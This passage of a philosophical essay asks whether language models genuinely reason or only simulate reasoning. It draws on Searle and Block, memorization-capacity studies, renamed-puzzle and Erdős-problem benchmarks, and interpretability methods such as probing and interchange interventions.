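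But a lookup table could print the same conclusion about the train, so a usable conclusion does not show that reasoning produced it. Chalmers's point about hurricanes gives a better reason to treat simulated heating and simulated reasoning differently. Heating a house means raising its temperature, and no pattern of interaction does that by itself. There is no equally obvious physical requirement for one belief to lead to another, and anyone who thinks there is one needs to say what it is.

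Harnad separately doubts that computation alone could produce human behavior. He thinks that most of what the brain does is sensing and moving "through and through", so adding sensors and limbs to a purely computational core would not enable it to do everything we do. He expects a successful machine to combine computation with other physical processes. If he is right, a computer program might be unable to copy a person, but it wouldn't follow that a complete copy, of whatever kind, would only simulate a person.

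### How far the objection concerns reasoning

Much of Harnad's argument concerns feeling. He objects to the thought experiment in which surgeons switch a man between neurons and silicon. If the switch turned off all feeling, the man would still say he was feeling something, because his behavior stays the same by stipulation. His failure to report a change therefore doesn't show that he still feels anything.

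Harnad distinguishes explaining what we can do from explaining why doing it feels like anything. He says a machine that could do everything a person can do, for a lifetime, would fully explain our abilities, "regardless of whether it did it via secretions or computations". If reasoning is one of those abilities, the furnace comparison gives no reason to deny it to a faithful copy. But he also holds that cognizing feels like something, so he would not call a machine that felt nothing a thinker. It is not clear that reasoning must be felt. People sometimes give up on a problem and find that the solution comes to them later, and some reasoning may have gone on unfelt in between.

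Block's doubts about simulated thinking and simulated experience differ only in degree. He finds it hardly obvious that manipulating descriptions of your thinking is itself thinking, and "still less obvious" that manipulating descriptions of your experiences and emotions amounts to having them.

Searle treats cognition and feeling alike. Love and pain, he writes, are "neither harder nor easier than cognition" for a computer, which can simulate all of them and duplicate none. But his main argument is about *intentionality*, the feature that makes a mental state about something, and he notes that undirected anxiety lacks it. The Chinese room argument therefore counts more directly against computer reasoning than against computer feeling, because a conclusion has to be about something, such as a train, while a vague unease need not be.

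Searle also allows that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities" without intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter position, on which a computer that merely simulates thought does not really calculate either. On Searle's own terms, one could say that a faithful copy of the traveler calculates when she must leave but does not reason about it, since its states are not about trains. But the adding machine's "4" leads only to other numerals, while the copy's state for the ten o'clock train has the same causal role as the traveler's belief. Anyone who still denies that this state is about a train must explain what more her belief has that makes it about one.

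## Which sense critics of language models intend

Critics who say that a language model "only imitates reasoning" may mean that it makes mistakes that a reasoner would not, which denies that the imitation succeeds. They may instead accept its answers but deny that it has the right organization. A few may agree with Searle that no organization would be enough. Most are not making Searle's objection, which would apply even to a perfect copy of a reasoner, since they think a language model is nothing like a copy.

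The best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", has been used in all these senses. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues (2021) argued for a limit on what language models can do, which is that they succeed only at tasks one can approach "by manipulating linguistic form". They also call a model a system for "haphazardly stitching together" forms it has seen in training. Yetman points out that this could be a claim about how the model works, that it draws at random from a stored table. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor is about not being fooled, since readers find meaning in fluent English when "the computer just reproduced the patterns". In lecture slides, Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, so a model of text alone would lack meaning however it worked inside.

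Critics who say that language models only simulate reasoning may mean that the models retrieve stored answers, that they depend on familiar wording, that their steps are not inferences, that their written reasoning only looks like reasoning, or that no program could reason at all. These claims need different evidence.

### Retrieving stored answers

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". He asked whether they can actually reason, rather than whether they can "fake reasoning" by giving correct answers from memory and pattern finding. He accepted that some of their answers are correct but denied that they have the organization of reasoning, as Block did with his machine. He compared the models to job candidates who are asked the well-known question about why manhole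 covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

To tell the two apart, his group used Blocks World, a standard set of puzzles about rearranging stacked blocks. In 2023, GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 percent of them. The researchers then renamed the objects and actions without changing the structure of the puzzles, so that blocks "crave" one another and the moves have names like "feast" and "attack". GPT-4's score fell sharply, although ordinary planning software solves the renamed puzzles easily. A system that works from a puzzle's structure should do equally well whatever the moves are called, so a model that solved the renamed puzzles as often as the originals would have refuted the charge.

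*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports how models from 2024 and early 2025 did on 600 original puzzles and 600 renamed ones. Llama 3.1, the best of the ordinary language models on the original puzzles, solved 376 of them and 5 of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to write a long chain of thought, solved 587 of the originals (98 percent) and 317 of the renamed ones (53 percent). It could not have solved 317 renamed puzzles only by matching familiar names, but the drop in its score shows that its performance still depended on the names.

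Kambhampati changed his criticism accordingly. In 2024 he saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan. A year later, he and his co-authors called the new models a clear improvement and said it was not yet settled whether they had moved beyond retrieval. They suggested that training on problems with checkable solutions gradually turns reasoning into retrieval, because the checker's verdicts teach the model to guess right the first time. Others still make the original criticism. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) cites Kambhampati for the retrieval view and describes the models as incapable of any reasoning that does not draw on memorized knowledge.

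Much depends on what "approximate" means. Yetman illustrates it with a translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. The program has stored *chaton* as the French for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it finds that three of the four letter pairs match those of "kitten" and answers *chaton* again. Retrieval of this kind can handle a word the program has never seen, but Yetman argues that the program must then represent features of its input, which a plain table does not do. One could still object that the program goes from a match to an answer in a single step, with no intermediate conclusions, but this objection concerns the kind of steps the program takes and now has little to do with memory.

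Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare models with Block's machine. They note that neural networks can memorize the answers to millions of randomly labeled examples, where there is no principle to learn, and that GPT-4's training text probably contained trillions of tokens. If models only reproduced that text, they would be "Blockheads come to life". Millière and Buckner propose treating this as a null hypothesis, the default explanation unless there is evidence against it, much as researchers try to rule out reflexes before they credit an animal with thought. They conclude that models can recite their training text but can also blend its patterns into something new.

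Block's machine has a reply to everything, but a model that relied on stored answers would run out of them as soon as the questions moved away from its training text. The claim that language models retrieve answers therefore also implies that their imitation of reasoning will fail on new problems, and experimenters can test this without looking inside the models.

The charge may also be true of only some answers. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) found that models trained to reason use reasoning and retrieval at once, and that reasoning tends to dominate in larger models, in subjects with checkable answers such as mathematics, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

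### Depending on familiar wording

Other critics accuse models of using surface features that usually go along with the right answer. Yetman recalls a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". The rule worked well on the usual test questions, but BERT did badly on questions researchers had written to break it.

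*Beyond Benchmarks*, the abstract of a talk Mirzadeh and Farajtabar gave for Apple, makes the same complaint about much newer models. It says that steady progress on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, hides dramatic failures when someone changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail. A competent reasoner would answer both versions correctly, so this charge denies that the imitation succeeds. It is the easiest of the charges to refute, because it is false of any model that scores as well on the altered problems as on the originals, even if it was true of earlier models.

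Critics often go further and conclude from such failures that a model does not reason at all. Yetman gives an example that counts against this inference. Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, tried every road or simply kept turning right. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a perfect map but found every route blocked by roadworks. Neither result shows how she was navigating. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines*, a reply to a paper that reported failures on complex problems, also argues that individual failures cannot prove that reasoning is absent.

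Human reasoners also fail the test. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that a rational choice should not depend on how the options are worded, and they found that people regularly violate this requirement. Still, a pattern of failures can be informative even if a single failure is not. BERT's errors followed word overlap so closely that researchers could identify the rule behind them, just as psychologists worked out children's faulty subtraction rules from their wrong answers.

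### Taking steps that are not inferences

A critic can accept that every answer is correct and still deny that the model inferred any of them. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. In his view, apparent logic in the output reflects regularities in the training text, and nothing in the model's design or training enforces logical rules.

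He proposes two measures of how closely a model keeps to logic. Both use κ(*y* | *x*), the probability that the model continues the text *x* with *y*. The first, ε, limits how much the model's predictions may change when someone rewrites *x* without changing its logic. The second, δ, concerns a rule of inference. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by that rule, κ(*y* | *x*) must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold for the rewritten versions.

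Suppose the text is "If the train has left, she needs a taxi. The train has left. So she needs a", and the model gives "taxi" a probability of 0.95. Reversing the first two sentences lowers the probability to 0.80. Then ε is at least 0.15, because the order of the premises should make no difference, and δ is at least 0.20. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have ε and δ of zero.

Højer says that even a perfect score would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. Yet he cites failures on reworded problems as evidence that models lack logic. If success on reworded problems cannot count in a model's favor, failure should not count so heavily against it. He could answer that the failures only illustrate his real point, that nothing guarantees logical consistency in models, but nothing guarantees it in people either.

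Højer describes models as Markov kernels, which specify only how outputs depend on inputs. A multiplication table and a program that does long multiplication are therefore the same kernel for the products in the table. Højer's criticism is about what happens between input and output, so this description does not supply the missing argument.

He considers this objection but doesn't think the elaborate processing inside a model changes the conclusion, since the model still learns to predict the most likely next token. He compares this to networks that learn to represent words as lists of numbers, which turned out to approximate a well-understood calculation on word statistics. That comparison shows that a complicated network can do something simple, but not that a language model does. A system might get better at predicting the next token by drawing inferences.

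Højer is therefore denying that models have the right organization, and evidence against this claim would have to come from inside the models. Researchers would need to find a state that holds an intermediate conclusion, change it, and see the later conclusions change to match, as the serial adder's answer changes when someone alters the carry.

### Writing that only looks like reasoning

Since many models now write out their steps, critics have begun to examine those steps. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that telling a model to think step by step makes it imitate the form of the worked solutions in its training text. They compare the model to a robot arm that has copied a welder's movements without learning anything about metal. They list five marks of true reasoning: combining known ideas in new ways, handling abstract symbols, understanding cause and effect,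 staying logically consistent, and applying principles to problems with an unfamiliar structure.

Their paper reports no experiments. It predicts that a model might add three-digit numbers correctly by imitating the carrying it has seen, but would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols because it could not work out the rules. No person could work them out from nothing either, so a fair test would have to state the rules or give examples. If a model then added reliably in a newly invented notation, that would refute the prediction.

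Shao and Cheng also give a reason to doubt their own conclusion. On their account, the probability of the final answer depends on the question and on all the steps the model has written so far. Those steps are intermediate states that affect the result, as the working definition of reasoning requires. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers the process at least analogous to a person thinking out loud, whose words affect what they think next. The critics need to show that the content of the steps does not affect the answer.

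*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, offers some evidence of this. The group trained small models on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the record of a standard search program looking for a way through it, and the path the program found. Because the search program follows strict rules, the researchers could check every line of the records the models wrote. A correct path often came with an invalid record. On grids without walls, where the search program would need very few steps, one model often wrote extremely long records.

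They then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found about as many correct paths as models trained with the right records, and performance fell only when the researchers mixed right and wrong records. The records therefore cannot have contributed information about the maze being solved.

Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Kambhampati calling such text "mumblings" and describes a related New York University study in which strings of dots replaced the written steps. According to Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, the model could not do the task when it had neither the steps nor the dots. So it needed the extra rounds of processing but not the words, and any reasoning it did must have happened in its internal activity while it printed the dots.

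These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought need not reflect how a model got its answer, but they do not show that the model didn't reason. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, allows that the intermediate text may make sense to researchers who study a model's mechanisms, though not to its users. People also invent reasons after the fact, and we don't conclude that they never had any. The results also come mostly from models whose training taught them nothing useful about the content of the steps. To test whether the written steps affect the answer in a model with ordinary training, one would have to change a step partway through, as one might change the 65 to 66 in Block's adding machine. If the later steps and the answer regularly changed as the new step implied, the model would be doing some of its reasoning in the written steps.

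Kempt and Lavie reply to the critics that imitating step-by-step reasoning can itself be reasoning. They think that the term "stochastic parrot" suited early language models, but that newer ones use their own output to test approaches and correct mistakes. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and say that it can be purely behavioral. They add that children often learn to reason by copying others before they understand why the method works.

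As a defense of behavior alone, this runs into Block's machine, which solves problems without any intellectual capacity of its own. If the phrase "one's own" is meant to exclude the machine, the definition is no longer purely behavioral. But Kempt and Lavie also have a better argument. The models imitate a procedure, and imitating a procedure can reproduce some of its organization. A child who copies the layout of long multiplication without understanding it is still multiplying, as long as each digit she writes depends on the digits before it. She would not be multiplying if she filled the page with the working from another sum and wrote down an answer she remembered. Kempt and Lavie observe that one wrong step in a model's chain of thought tends to spoil the answer, which suggests that the model is like the child who is multiplying. The models that learned from the wrong mazes are more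 like the child who remembered the answer, except that nobody knows how they found theirs.

### Denying that any program could reason

Few critics of language models go as far as Searle, and some who seem to agree with him are making a different claim. In 2024, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whom Kempt and Lavie discuss, distinguished computation, a relation between inputs and outputs, from causal reasoning. People have theories about how the world works, so they can expect things their data do not show and rule out others as impossible. Felin and Holweg argue that language models cannot do this because they have only data and no experience of the world. But a program could also contain a theory, and computation in Chalmers's sense includes the organization between input and output. Their argument is better read as denying that today's models have the right organization. A model that reliably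 predicted the effects of an action unlike anything in its training text would be evidence against that claim.

Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, also in 2024, used a mathematical proof to argue that nobody could build a system with human-level cognition by computational means, because this would require impossible resources even under ideal conditions. They allow that human thinking may itself be computation, so on their view a program with the right organization might well reason, but engineers have no feasible way of producing one. If someone did produce a system that matched people in general with feasible resources, the proof would still be valid, but its assumptions would not describe how that system was built.

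Bender's definition of meaning comes closer to denying that organization is enough. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, reorganizing the internals of a model that has received only text will not supply that relation. A program that received images or controlled a robot might still have the right relation to the world, and researchers could look for states in it that track the things its words refer to.

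Searle had already rejected this response with his example of the robot. Neither a language model's answers nor discoveries about its internal states would refute him. Evidence bearing on his claim would have to come from brains, for example a complete explanation of how a brain state gets its meaning from its causes and effects alone.

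## Whether language models answer from memory

A language model can answer a question from memory only if the question, or a close variant, appeared in its training data and the model has the capacity to store such examples. Researchers can investigate both conditions without examining the model's internals.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small language models on text with no patterns to learn. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048 (2^11), so a token carried 11 bits of information and a string carried 704. Seeing part of a string doesn't help in guessing the rest, so a model can predict these strings better than chance only by storing something about them.

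The measurement relies on the fact that a model that predicts a string well can also be used to compress it. If two people have copies of the same model, one can send the other a string in shortened form by leaving out what the model already predicts. A token to which the model gives probability *p* then takes −log₂(*p*) bits. If the model treats all 2,048 possible tokens as equally likely, each token takes 11 bits and a 64-token string takes the full 704. If training raises the probability of each correct token to one half, each token takes 1 bit and the string takes 64, so the model must have stored the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these reductions over all the strings in the training set.

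The total stored grew with the training set until it reached a ceiling. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the digits used to record each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored nothing.

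Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from published work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of models, using a method based on Morris and colleagues' method. Nobody has shown that any of these figures holds for the largest commercial models, but a rough figure is enough for a comparison with lookup tables.

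At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. Shieber's formula gives the longest conversation that a table of a given size can cover, which here is 2.5 seconds of speech. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the limit is 2.4 seconds. Even if the model used 32 bits in every parameter to store replies, the limit would be only 2.7 seconds. The choice of estimate makes little difference because the formula takes the logarithm of the storage. A model that makes sense for several minutes, whatever one says to it, therefore cannot be Block's machine.

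Multiplication is a closer case. A table of every product of two numbers of up to five digits has 10^10 entries and takes about 3.3 × 10^11 bits, less than a tenth of the trillion-parameter model's capacity. With six digits, the table needs 4 × 10^13 bits, about eleven times that capacity. A model of this size that could multiply any two six-digit numbers therefore could not be looking up whole products, but success with five-digit numbers would not settle the question.

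### What a small store can still hold

A model's store can be far too small for a table of conversations and still have plenty of room for an exam. Suppose a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions, has 1,000 questions, each 2,000 characters long including its answer. At about one bit per character, the whole benchmark takes 2 million bits, less than a millionth of the trillion-parameter model's store. The same model could therefore have memorized the entire exam without having a table for anything else. Memorized answers would also fool Shieber's judge who keeps to prepared topics.

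A small store can also hold rules. BERT's word-overlap rule takes one line to state and applies to any pair of sentences. The translation program that Yetman describes can apply its entry for "kitten" to any word with nearly the same spelling. Neither system is a table of all its answers, but few people would say that either reasons. The limit on storage therefore rules out Block's machine, but not shallow rules or recall from a compressed store.

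Morris and colleagues also looked at what happens when a model's memory is full. They trained models on deduplicated passages of web text, which does contain patterns. Models trained on very small sets memorized the passages and could complete one from its first 32 tokens. As the training set approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text. Once the set exceeded that capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and rapidly got better at predicting new text. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between them, which also helps it with passages it hasn't seen. A child told to remember every product up to 999 × 999 would have a similar reason to learn long multiplication.

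The models with the largest training sets could complete passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen. So even a word-for-word completion doesn't prove that a model stored the passage. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" after seeing that question in training. It may have remembered the 31-digit answer or calculated it.

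Commercial models are trained on far more text than they could store. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about 0.002 bits of storage for each token. If a token is four characters long and carries four bits, the model could store about one part in 2,000 of its training text, or about 7 billion tokens. That is more than enough to hold every well-known exam.

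It is hard to find out which part a model kept. One method is to check whether the model predicts a text unusually well, which suggests it has seen the text before. Morris and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the training set had about 19 million samples, the method scored 0.96 at telling which texts the model had trained on. With about 171 million samples, it scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. They conclude that the method can't identify an average training text in today's models. But they had removed duplicates, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model remembers a text it has seen hundreds of times, such as an exam question that appears on hundreds of websites.

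### Changing the problem

A tester who can't tell whether a model has memorized a question can change the question so that the memorized answer is wrong. A word problem containing three whole numbers from 1 to 100 has a million versions. A model that had memorized only the published version would fail nearly all the others, so a model that solves them all is not recalling answers.

A model that still answers correctly when the numbers change might be recalling a recipe, such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", which works for any numbers. Adding an irrelevant number exposes the recipe if it takes the numbers in order. Apple's researchers reported failures on school problems altered in both ways. Failures after the numbers change suggest a stored answer, though bad arithmetic could also cause them. Failures after an irrelevant detail is added suggest a recipe, or a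 model that assumes, as schoolchildren often do, that every number in an exam question is there for a reason.

Renaming a puzzle's objects, as Kambhampati's group did, shows whether a model depends on familiar words. Making a puzzle longer is a less reliable test than it seems. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method takes a few lines to state, but *n* disks require 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A player who follows the method but makes an average of one mistake in a thousand moves will finish 10 disks without a mistake about 36 percent of the time, and 15 disks almost never. A model that must write out every move may also reach the limit on the length of its answer. Either problem could make its score collapse between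 10 and 15 disks even if it used the same method throughout, so the collapse would not show that it had been recalling the shorter solutions.

Success on the shorter puzzles doesn't settle the question either, since the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks. Asking for a program that prints the moves avoids the problem of length, but textbooks contain that program too. A better test would start with the disks scattered over the three pegs in a legal arrangement, so that a model can't simply copy the textbook sequence. The tester would then learn more from a modest number of disks than from a very large one.

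### Answers that were already in print

Testers can rule out a stored answer by asking a question that nobody has answered. Mathematics suits this kind of test because people can recognize a correct proof that they could not have found themselves. However, it is hard to know that nobody has answered the question.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. The model had found solutions that were already in print, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers quickly withdrew the claim after criticism.

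Other problems that AI appeared to solve had also been solved before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to produce a proof for problem 333 and posted it on Christmas morning. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that problem 397 had been a question in a 2012 competition for selecting China's mathematics team. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that the website listed as open. Its system had solved four and found old solutions to nine more.

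These cases differ in whether the model answered from memory. A system that searches the literature and returns a paper has looked the answer up outside the model. A system that writes out a proof of a result from 1977 may have remembered the old proof or found one itself. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has seen the test questions to a student who found the answer key on the internet. The student's good marks are poor evidence of understanding, but they don't prove that she copied.

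Methods can come from earlier work too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made advances on ten open problems, with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This check doesn't show where a proof's ideas came from, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

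The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that people announce the successes of these systems and not their failures. People also often leave out how many attempts the system needed, how much help it had and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Without that information, it is hard to tell from a handful of solved problems how the system solved them or how often it could do so again.

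### Problems nobody had solved

In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, created a benchmark to address most of these complaints. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes how Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open on his website. He required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. No proof of any of them was known in August 2026, so a model whose training text ended before then cannot have read one.

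Each conjecture in the Erdős benchmark is stated in Lean, and the model must prove or disprove it. Some conjectures are false, and a model can get credit for these by disproving them, unless Lean's axioms cannot settle the question either way. Two earlier collections of open problems instead required a particular object as the answer, such as a network with certain properties, and knowingly included problems for which no such object may exist. One collection's organizers estimated that 10 to 40 percent of its problems were unsolvable for this reason.

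The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 worth of computing and 72 hours. It has software for writing and checking proofs and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. The library probably makes little difference. In an earlier benchmark by Adamczewski, models with it did no better than models without it, though all of them had presumably been trained on much of the same mathematics.

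Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. They tried 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures between two and five times without success.

These solutions refute the claim that the model can only retrieve stored answers, since nobody had solved the problems before. An earlier solution might still turn up in a forgotten paper, as one did for problem 333, but that is much less likely here because specialists have worked on most of these problems for decades and would probably know of it.

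The 63 failures do not show that the model was retrieving the rest of the time. Most mathematicians would also score zero, and the requirement to write in Lean makes the task harder for a model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 with an 18-page argument. Writing the argument in Lean took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the original could cite.

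Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs contain three different arguments. Astra proved problem 126 four times, again with three different arguments. Block's machine could also vary its answers, by picking at random among stored replies, but Astra had no stored solutions to these problems to pick from. On other problems it succeeded only occasionally, proving problem 571 once in three attempts, after 41 hours of work.

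Those hours went on writing and checking attempts, so the achievement came from the model and its software together. Liu, who works on such systems, gives a case in which using one seems to have made the difference. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, produced a wrong proof for a question in algebra. Rethlas, a program in which one copy of a model writes a proof and another looks for errors, found a correct proof with GPT-5.5 in 44 minutes. This is one example chosen by someone with an interest in the program, but it shows how a system can reach an answer that its model did not give when asked directly.

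### Testing on unpublished answers

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is, which is a drawback in a test. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, instead uses questions that its contributors have answered in their own research but never published. A model cannot have read the answers, and every question has a short proof.

In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten such questions. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submitted proofs on correctness, originality and citation, without knowing their source. For seven of the ten questions, at least one proof received a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the referees' judgments are subjective and that referees must repeat the work for each new system. They also suspect that the questions may be too easy for current models. Easy questions work just as well for testing recall, though, as long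 as their answers have stayed private.

### Later solutions

Other people have since solved more of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that records the solutions, listed 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month. According to the page, no model that Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions.

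That release consisted of 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI has not made public. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant, so this announcement, unlike most earlier ones, includes a rough count of attempts. Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen.

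OpenAI also said that it had produced nearly every paper by giving one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said people should treat such claims "as unverified" until the company releases the model and others can repeat the work. His caution applies to how the model produced the proofs. A proof that Lean has checked is correct regardless of who found it, as long as the Lean statement matches the problem. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model did not copy the solution.

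Results that people and models produce together are harder to interpret. Liu notes that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Alpöge said he had found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. If the proof holds up, it will still be unclear to outsiders how much of the reasoning was his.

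### New answers from old methods

A critic can accept that these answers are new but argue that the model had stored the methods. Adamczewski and Bloom partly agree. They say that choosing open problems stops a model from reciting an exact result, but that their solutions often combine existing ideas and techniques. Even a famously hard problem may need only a small change to a known method.

The solution to Problem 548 is new but made of familiar materials. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. A tree is a connected network without loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and Astra proved the whole conjecture.

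Its proof counts one collection in two ways. Each member of the collection is an ordering of the network's *n* points, together with a marked later point that a line joins to the first. If the network has *m* lines, each line can supply the first point and the marked point in two ways, depending on which end comes first, and the other *n* − 1 places can be filled in (*n* − 1)! ways, so the collection has 2*m*(*n* − 1)! members.

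Now suppose the network does not contain some tree with *k* points. Astra showed, by building the tree up step by step, that the collection then has at most (*k* − 2)*n*! members. So 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, and dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

Counting a collection in two ways and building up a structure step by step are standard techniques that must have appeared many times in the model's training data, but no one had written down this collection together with an argument that limits its size. Specialists had missed the proof for more than sixty years, although it is easy to follow and Bloom calls it "surprisingly short and elegant".

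Other solutions may borrow more or less from earlier research. Problem 126 concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs from a set. For the set {1, 3, 5}, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes dividing them are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that for a set of *n* numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. For a million numbers, leaving aside constant factors, that raises the minimum from about 14 to 1,000. The three proofs of this result are short and use elementary methods. Bloom considers problem 571 the hardest of the five and says it will take some time to work out how its proof relates to earlier research.

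If the model combines stored methods to reach answers that were not stored, it is more like a child doing long multiplication with memorized products than like a table of stored answers. A critic who still wants to call this "retrieval" would have to find some difference between how the model and the child combine the pieces. Behavioral tests help little here, because the critic and the defender now expect the same answers.

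## What has been found inside language models

To learn how a model uses what it has stored, researchers must look at what happens before it answers. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of *layers*, each of which reads the numbers and adds to them. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. A researcher with access to a model can record every activation exactly, replace any of them and run the model again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Finding out what the activations mean is harder, because nobody designed or labeled them. The field that attempts this is *mechanistic interpretability*.

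### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest method is *probing*. To test whether a certain layer registers that a text is about politicians, a researcher runs the model on many texts, some about politicians and some not, and saves the activations. She then trains a small separate program, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. If the probe does well on new texts, the layer contains the information. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who review much of this research in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), warn that the examples need careful choosing. A probe trained only to tell politicians from vegetables might be detecting people in general rather than politicians.

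A probe can also find information that the model never uses. According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables the system to behave reliably where the thing is concerned, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nothing the map's owner does depends on the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. A probe tests only the first of these conditions. Testing the others requires changing the state and seeing whether the behavior changes to match.

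*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of such tests. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs a network on one input, the source, and saves part of its internal state. She then runs it on another input, the base, and partway through replaces the same part of the state with the saved one. She makes the corresponding exchange in an algorithm she thinks the network follows. If the network and the algorithm give the same output, the hypothesis has passed one test. Copying the carry from one run of the serial adder into another was an exchange of this kind.

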